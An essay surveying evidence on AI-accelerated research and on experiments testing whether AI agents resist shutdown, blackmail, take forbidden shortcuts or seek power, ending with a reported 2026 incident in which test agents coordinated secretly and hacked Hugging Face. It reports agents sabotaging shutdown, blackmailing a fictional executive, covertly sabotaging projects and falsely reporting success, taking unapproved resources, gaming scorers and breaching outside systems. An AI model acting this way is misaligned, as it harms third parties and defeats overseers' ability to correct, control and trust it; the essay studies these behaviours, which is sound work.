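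Small experiments can also miss improvements that work only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger one 4 times as efficient. If companies stopped getting more chips, they would lose the part of their apparent software progress that came from growth in scale. Davidson agrees that this counts against a software intelligence explosion, but he thinks the effect is small because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

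### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

By late 2026, outsiders had some measurements to compare with these models. Anthropic let METR examine its internal records from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment and did not try out the unreleased models itself.

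METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and it would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

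The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks, it got figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. The index also has no natural unit. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, and a point near the top of the scale may represent a larger or smaller practical difference than one near the bottom.

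METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. METR mostly saw people doing research faster with AI help, which is an early stage of the process Good described.

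The forum writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains with a lot of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI researchers for that speedup. Anthropic's models did not speed up similarly until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so perhaps Anthropic was late in getting the same benefit.

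This fits the public scores well and also fits METR's view that AI was not the main cause at first. A late benefit from reinforcement learning should leave Anthropic on a steeper but straight line, whereas AI that keeps getting better at research should bend the line upwards again. METR may have seen evidence that favours one explanation over the other, but Anthropic removed from the public report most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

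The redactions also leave r unknown. The pace could double even if r is below 1, because a company could speed up once by handing routine programming to AI and then stay at the new speed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That would be important evidence against Erdil, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

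Staff impressions are a poor substitute for such data. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, and for counting one missing answer as a "no".

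The timing of the assessment also matters for control. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below a doubling and said the company might plausibly have exceeded a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, a possibility the public learned of in November.

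### OpenAI's record of prediction errors

Benchmarks become less informative as models approach full marks, which is one reason to look for a measure that doesn't. In his post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes pretraining loss and gives the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to what actually comes next at each point in the text, so lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct continuation rose from about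 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the third model.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models, leaving out one that OpenAI had not released. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

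Reinforcement learning can't explain this change, because the measurement is taken before reinforcement learning starts. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company would then have applied two years of ordinary human research, along with its unused computing capacity, in a few months. That would make the old line unusually flat and the new one unusually steep. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, only that anyone who credits AI should have to rule it out first. That seems fair, because the data come from one company and most of the acceleration appears in the few models it has trained since early 2026.

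Other measures don't show such a sharp break either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this difference between measures: models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Loss also doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

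In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in reply to Pachocki. He writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and that people have often overestimated the figure (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

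This makes Good's feedback more plausible. If progress came mainly from larger training runs, its pace would depend on how fast companies could build data centres, which AI researchers could do little to speed up. They can do much more to improve algorithms. Erdil's objection still applies, however, because Kaplan also calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a company may need expensive experiments to learn how to train a model cheaply.

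The gains credited to "algorithms" may also include gains from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and public training text from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the level McCandlish mentions, so the balance between text and methods may be different at full scale.

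### From mathematics to office work

Some of the most impressive evidence of AI ability comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the result in *The Mathocalypse*. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof relied on an entirely new construction.

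AI models have done less well at more ordinary research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from Epoch AI's work and had people grade the results by the standard Epoch applies to its employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on average, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

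Hong, Burnham and Bye describe a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra set too short a limit on the answers of the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A mathematician using a proof checker would have caught a comparable mistake in a proof at once, but nothing in the experiment automatically flagged this one.

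That difference probably explains much of the gap. Developers can use reinforcement learning wherever a program can check the answer, and formal proofs are the ideal case. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, which did not speed up, was an index based on unusual machine-learning problems that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

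AI systems are general enough to work on very different subjects, which no chess program could do, but they are not equally good at all of them. A single score can hide this unevenness. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 with 167.

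None of this is very reassuring, because AI systems can become useful for a task suddenly. If a system's work meets 65% of Epoch's requirements, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes, but that is unnecessary once the work meets all of them. Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making, which it had already dropped from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. To be dangerous, a system would need the particular skills that help it gain power or avoid correction, but not the ability to do every job at Epoch.

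### Skills that matter for control

Researchers have measured some of those skills much better than others. For long tasks, METR usually times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure. A high score is good evidence that an agent can carry out a long project, but weaker evidence that it could plan for weeks against people trying to find and stop it.

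Cyber operations are easier to test, because a break-in either works or it doesn't. The benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including cybersecurity. Another of the fields is recursive self-improvement, so at least one public test now covers a skill that Good's argument depends on.

Their list leaves out persuasion, which researchers have studied mostly in short conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models and measured how much the participants' opinions changed. Additional training for persuasion made the models more convincing but less accurate. Experiments that measure shifts in strangers' views of a policy provide little evidence about whether a model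 could persuade an engineer, over several months, to hand over a password or ignore an alarm.

The list also leaves out physical work. The benchmark covers chip and hardware design, which an AI system can do entirely on a computer, but not making chips, replacing failed servers or running power stations. A system that surpassed every engineer at design might still depend on people for all of this work.

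## Experiments on shutdown, resources and forbidden shortcuts

Researchers test the capability and the propensity of AI systems separately. In a capability test, they tell or strongly encourage a model to do something dangerous, to find out whether it can. In a propensity test, they give it a job in which a dangerous action would be useful and see whether it takes that action. If the theorems about optimal agents are any guide to real ones, researchers should see some models resist shutdown or take extra resources in propensity tests simply because doing so helps with the job.

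Propensity is harder to measure, because a model may behave differently in a test for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. One such reason is ambiguous instructions. A model told to solve ten problems and also to allow a shutdown after the fifth cannot do both. If it carries on, it may only have misjudged which instruction mattered more.

The models in these experiments may also have been role-playing. Language models learn partly from fiction, so a prompt that reads like the start of a thriller may lead a model to continue the story. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare such a model to an actor playing a gangster, whose behaviour on stage does not predict how he will behave at home.

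A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can distort results. The model may behave unusually well because it predicts that it will be graded, or unusually badly because it predicts that its actions will have no real consequences.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when the researchers had told it in advance to comply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same less often.

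Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, examined the reasons. In their version of the test, the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown in the middle would prevent it from finishing. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each set of instructions:

- With no advance warning, it went straight on to the command that would shut it down in 7% of runs.
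- With a warning that a shutdown might come and that it must comply, it did so in 84%.
- With a clear statement that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it did so in 100%.

The first figure does not mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of shutdowns, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any other action as non-compliance, including an attempt to save its work. When they also told the model that they would wipe it and that its successor would replace it, it still complied every time. The clearer instructions worked equally well on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. When the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers, all three complied even under the original instructions.

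This is good evidence against a general survival drive in these models, since such a drive should not disappear when the maths is finished. The model's written reasoning also supports this conclusion, because whenever the model failed to comply after a warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or save its progress. It also often wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle, so evaluation awareness may have affected the results.

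In a follow-up, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than another clear instruction to stop. An operator would have little reason to expect that difference.

A commenter on the post correctly objects that a drive to finish a task is the motive that instrumental convergence predicts. Russell's coffee robot doesn't fear death either, and Palisade's published paper (Schlatter and colleagues, 2026) attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks. But the experiment showed that an explicit instruction could outweigh this motive. The commenter doubts that developers could write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut a more capable system might find.

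AI models may sometimes resist shutdown for reasons unrelated to finishing a task. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to prevent other models from being shut down. The researchers suggest that the models may have picked up a human reluctance to harm others.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, each playing "Alex", an agent that read and sent email for a fictional company. From the emails, the model learned that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. In the main version, the model also had the goal of serving American interests, a goal the company no longer shared. In that version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%, while Llama 4 Maverick never did.

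Other versions tested the threat and the goal separately. When the replacement had the same aims and the model had no assigned goal, Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 never did. In a related scenario, the company guaranteed that it would not replace the model but adopted a direction that conflicted with the model's goal. Every model leaked confidential documents to a rival there, at rates from 4% to 100%. With neither a threat nor a conflicting goal, no model attempted blackmail, and there was one leak. The threats and goals therefore caused the behaviour.

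However, the high rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also made blackmail look like the only way to succeed. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the chief executive could not be reached.

Clearer instructions helped less in the blackmail tests than in the shutdown tests. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%.

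Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This suggests that tests may understate how often a model would misbehave, but does not prove it, because whatever led the model to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely.

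Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, compare this kind of research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Those researchers relied on striking anecdotes, and the trainers of a chimpanzee named Nim were unknowingly prompting his signs. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the AI studies also rely on anecdotes, often lack control conditions and a clear theory, and describe models as though they had human intentions. They add that a frightening cover story can make ordinary confusion look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver between them without anyone considering it a threat to humanity.

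The dessert example is a strong objection to the original shutdown test but a weaker one to the blackmail study, which had control conditions and found no blackmail in them. The comparison with an actor is also less reassuring once a model has a real email account, because a threat sent in character still reaches its victim. Uuk and colleagues argue more narrowly that if a harmful act is the only way to keep a goal, choosing it may be problem-solving rather than self-preservation. They also note that the blackmail study looked only at sudden crises, not at quieter methods such as hiding abilities or collecting resources in advance.

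In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trace the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. They think a model working as an agent fell back on what it had learned from predicting text and treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name. Role-play may therefore be part of the explanation, but Anthropic still had to train the behavior out.

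Training on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave good reasons for the behaviour, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of chats, in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward no longer blackmail people in this test.

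But a model can score well on this test and still misbehave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the measured rate without improving behaviour in their broader checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

New scenarios still produce bad behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional research project that goes ahead over the AI agent's objections. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported success. It covertly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did so once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Most of those ten sometimes interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues warn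 against using the results to rank models, because they had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by testing Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

To try to avoid both drama and ambiguity, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service is running out of money. The agent can scale services down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the machine the agent works on will soon shut down, and the agent can ask for more time or tamper with the controls. The prompt never suggests the shortcut, so the agent has to discover it in the files and tools.

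Ten models did every task three times in each of eight versions, making 1,680 runs. A program checked what had changed on the computer, so the main count did not depend on what a model wrote about its reasons. After two corrections by hand, the total was 86 runs with a shortcut, or 5.1%. The study's total and the differences it reports between versions give these counts:

| Version of the tasks | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
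|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Vague rule about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

In some of the 86 cases, the models broke no rule, because two versions permitted the shortcut. When the rule was clear and the official route worked, models took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs (2%). Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling models that the task was critical made no difference.

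The two versions that permitted the shortcut test the theory most directly. Permission was the same in both, but models took the shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it did not. This supports the view that they chose it as a means to an end, which was usually the assigned task. A separate review of the transcripts confirmed 83 of the 86 cases as shortcuts towards the task. In 74 of those 83, the model had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a similar document before acting.

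Models responded very differently to the same obstacle. When the official route could not cover a shortage of 500 credits, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases in which a model took a shortcut. The other eight models together took shortcuts in 2.2% of their runs, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took one.

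Some of the final reports were false. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no clear evidence that any model was planning strategically against its users. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Either reminding them of the policy or giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck reduced this to 4 of 18.

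### Models as system administrators

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested whether models would seek power when no obstacle pushed them to do so. They had seven models each administer a Linux computer through ten tasks in a row, and looked for actions that went beyond what a task needed. For example, a model asked to secure remote access might add its own key so that it could return later. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the transcripts and flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of the 51 flags.

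After correction, the rates ranged from 0 for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other five models below 2%. Some of Gemini's cases look more like confusion than power-seeking, because it had access to the names of later tasks and began some of them without waiting for instructions. People checked a sample of the 2,749 unflagged tasks, found no mistakes, and assumed that the judge had missed nothing in the rest, so the correction could only lower the rates.

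The study also had a positive control, a test in which the behaviour should certainly appear. Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire more privileges and persist despite termination signals, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. The low rates therefore do not come from a judge that never flags anything, but a judge that detects blatant power-seeking could still miss a model that was trying to be subtle.

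Threatening models with termination for poor results did not raise the overall rate of power-seeking. Task length mattered more. Models showed power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took them 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1.0% of tasks that took five or fewer. Longer tasks might give models more reason to overstep their permissions, or just more time to get confused.

The low rates don't include another result, which the study scored separately. Partway through some runs, the model received an alert with the correct security code, instructing it to abandon its work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts. Claude's stated reasons were that an attacker might have copied the code and that the alert had arrived as an ordinary user message. The objection had some merit, since anyone could sabotage an agent that stopped whenever it received a plausible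 message telling it to. But the refusals are hard to interpret, because the models had no good way to check who had sent the alert.

### Requests that a model can verify

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave models a way to check whether a request to stop was genuine. The team included Thornley, who proposed the gaps in preferences that might make agents easier to switch off. The researchers took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off at some point, inserted a request to stop, and had a model respond from there. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature.

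The 63,000 tests covered every combination of 150 recordings, six kinds of request, ten positions for the request and seven models. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and in 3.6% of those based on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4% for SWE-chat, a set of recordings of real developers working with AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each failed to comply in at most 0.3% of tests in all three settings, whereas Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of the Terminal-Bench 2 tests.

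The researchers had also run the two benchmarks without any way to verify a request. In a further test, they hid fake stop requests in files that the agent had to read, where the right response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Failed to stop, with verification | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
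| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of cases when it could not verify the request, and in no cases when it could. It rarely obeyed fake requests. Much of the apparent resistance may therefore be caution about who is giving the order. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems more obedient without verification, but it also stopped for most of the fake requests.

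In the SWE-chat tests, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the shutdown request was genuine. Kimi K3 postponed one shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. It treated a budget warning that told it to stop at once as a reason to hurry.

The reasons models gave, which may differ from the real causes, varied with the setting. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason was suspicion of the request, at 38.6% of failures, mostly from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check. Putting the task first accounted for 12% of failures on SWE-bench Verified, 22% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 26% on SWE-chat. Models gave no explanation for over half of the failures on SWE-bench Verified. Nearly a fifth of the failures on SWE-chat look like mistakes, because the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

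The tests based on developers' recordings are probably the most realistic. Two other language models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Their average score for these tests was 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use, while the two benchmarks scored at least 0.95. These scores do not measure whether the tested models themselves recognised the tests.

### Why the rates differ so much

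The benchmark *SurvAIval* (2026) found much higher rates. The 15 models it tested showed self-preservation in 30% of episodes in which eight kinds of pressure were all high. In 24%, the model's behaviour also blocked the outcome that threatened it. That figure halved when the model faced restriction instead of permanent deletion. Across a larger set of scenarios, models showed self-preservation most often, in 69% of episodes, when someone asked them to give up access or computing power.

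This does not necessarily conflict with the low rates elsewhere. *Instrumental Choices* raised the importance of the task, whereas *SurvAIval* raised what the agent itself stood to lose. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also describe a study by Hopman and colleagues (2026) that used realistic scenarios involving self-preservation and resources. Rates there were low but changed greatly with short additions to the prompt that encouraged the model to act more independently. A model's propensity depends so much on the situation that no single percentage can describe it. The high figure for giving up resources matters most for the argument about loss of control, since an agent that keeps its access and computing power is harder to correct.

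### Whether training or capability raises the rates

If instrumental convergence works as its proponents expect, reinforcement learning might strengthen it by rewarding whatever helps a model succeed. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 snapshots of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think from different stages of its training. It used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 prompts about behaviors such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deception. A judge model classifies each answer by whether it expresses such reasoning.

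The rate was 25.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 38.2% after further training on preferences between answers. It peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% by the end. The rate for a larger version of the model also fell overall, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

This counts against the prediction that more reinforcement learning always increases power-seeking. But two judges disagreed about nearly a third of the answers on average, and almost half at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). If the model learned to reason at greater length, some answers from later in training may have been cut off before reaching anything a judge would flag. The training rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. Training on long tasks with real obstacles might have a different effect.

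Older evidence points the other way. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) summarises the results of questionnaires that Perez and colleagues gave to language models in 2023. Larger models' answers showed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and answers from models with more training on human feedback showed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. However, a model's questionnaire answers may differ from its behaviour when it uses tools.

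Comparisons between models do not show a simple link with capability either. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, and the fairly small Qwen 3.8 27B was among the worst at stopping when asked. Capable models may also have had better safety training, which would hide any effect of capability. In *SysAdmin*, Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest record partly because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five steps, which left it fewer opportunities to cheat.

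### Low rates at large scale

A failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million requests to stop. Most would probably do little harm, since the model would usually finish a repair that nobody wanted any more. The number of failures matters more when a single one could do lasting damage. Even when a model refused to stop in these tests, its operators might still have been able to shut it down from outside.

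A clean test record doesn't rule out a low rate of forbidden shortcuts. GPT-5.5 took none in 168 runs, but a model that takes them in 1.8% of runs would also have a clean record about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence would take about three million runs without a shortcut, all of them representative of real use.

Failures would probably be concentrated in particular situations. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 6.1% of the SWE-chat tests overall, but in 18.2% of those with a simple request to stop. A change in how a company words its requests could therefore cause many copies of a model to fail at once. Blocking official routes sharply raised the failure rate in *Instrumental Choices*. Such blocks are common in offices, where permissions expire and managers go on holiday.

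### A real chance of lasting control

The models in these tests could gain some credits, a little more time or a completed task, but nothing close to lasting control. A model that behaves well when little is at stake might still seek almost complete control if it were available, as Tarsney's results suggest. Taking another team's credits also does not show that a model would take power from humanity.

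Researchers cannot give a model a real chance to gain lasting control over humans without creating the danger they want to study, so they would have to fake one. A model capable of using a real chance might also be good at recognising a fake. If it had a goal that conflicted with its developers' aims, it could do best by behaving well until it expected an attempt to take control to succeed, like Bostrom's pi-calculating agent.

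Even the most realistic of these studies would miss such an agent. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score on their test. They also gave models their goals in the instructions, so the results do not cover goals that a model might acquire in training. They suggest repeating the test on models deliberately trained to have bad goals, which would at least show whether the test can detect a goal known to be there.

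## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that AI agents they were testing for hacking skill had targeted systems outside the test, including those of real companies. Because the victims were real, these cases avoid one weakness of the experiments on shutdown and blackmail. However, they are harder to interpret because nobody had arranged the conditions to isolate a cause.

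### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of what followed, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. For each problem, an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that 198 of the problems had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that some may have no solution.

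*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible problem found that it could leave notes for other agents in an internal service that supplied them with software. Other agents saw the notes and replied. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

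The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any problem without solving it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got the flag, so they could have got full marks this way without attacking anyone. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check their methods, so most of their work went into fooling it. They tried to replace the programs they had to break into with easier ones, and looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

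On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents combined stolen credentials with previously unknown security flaws to break into the company's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. The incident lasted about four and a half days, including two and a half inside the company's systems, according to Hugging Face's corrected figures in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

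Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, presumably for reasons unrelated to the attack, since OpenAI did not yet know about it. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes it to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own agents were responsible, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). On July 19, after a security alert, OpenAI discovered that agents had also gained administrator control of one of its research clusters.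 The agents could read 956 stored secrets there, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On July 20, OpenAI found the connection with Hugging Face.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a previous message board and found that agents had got online without permission. On June 27, staff traced another alert to agents in a hacking test, but decided not to stop the run. A week later, the agents overloaded the software service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, but the people leading the response did not realise how important the board was. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

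### How training may have contributed

OpenAI thinks training helped produce this behaviour. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. Some of this earned reward. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software instead broke into the system that held the original, copied it and received a high reward.

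Unauthorised communication also became more common during that run. OpenAI had trained some agents to work in teams, and it believes the habit of communicating carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. It had also trained the research model to be persistent, which is useful on hard problems. But if a problem is impossible, every honest approach fails, and an agent that keeps trying is left with only dishonest approaches.

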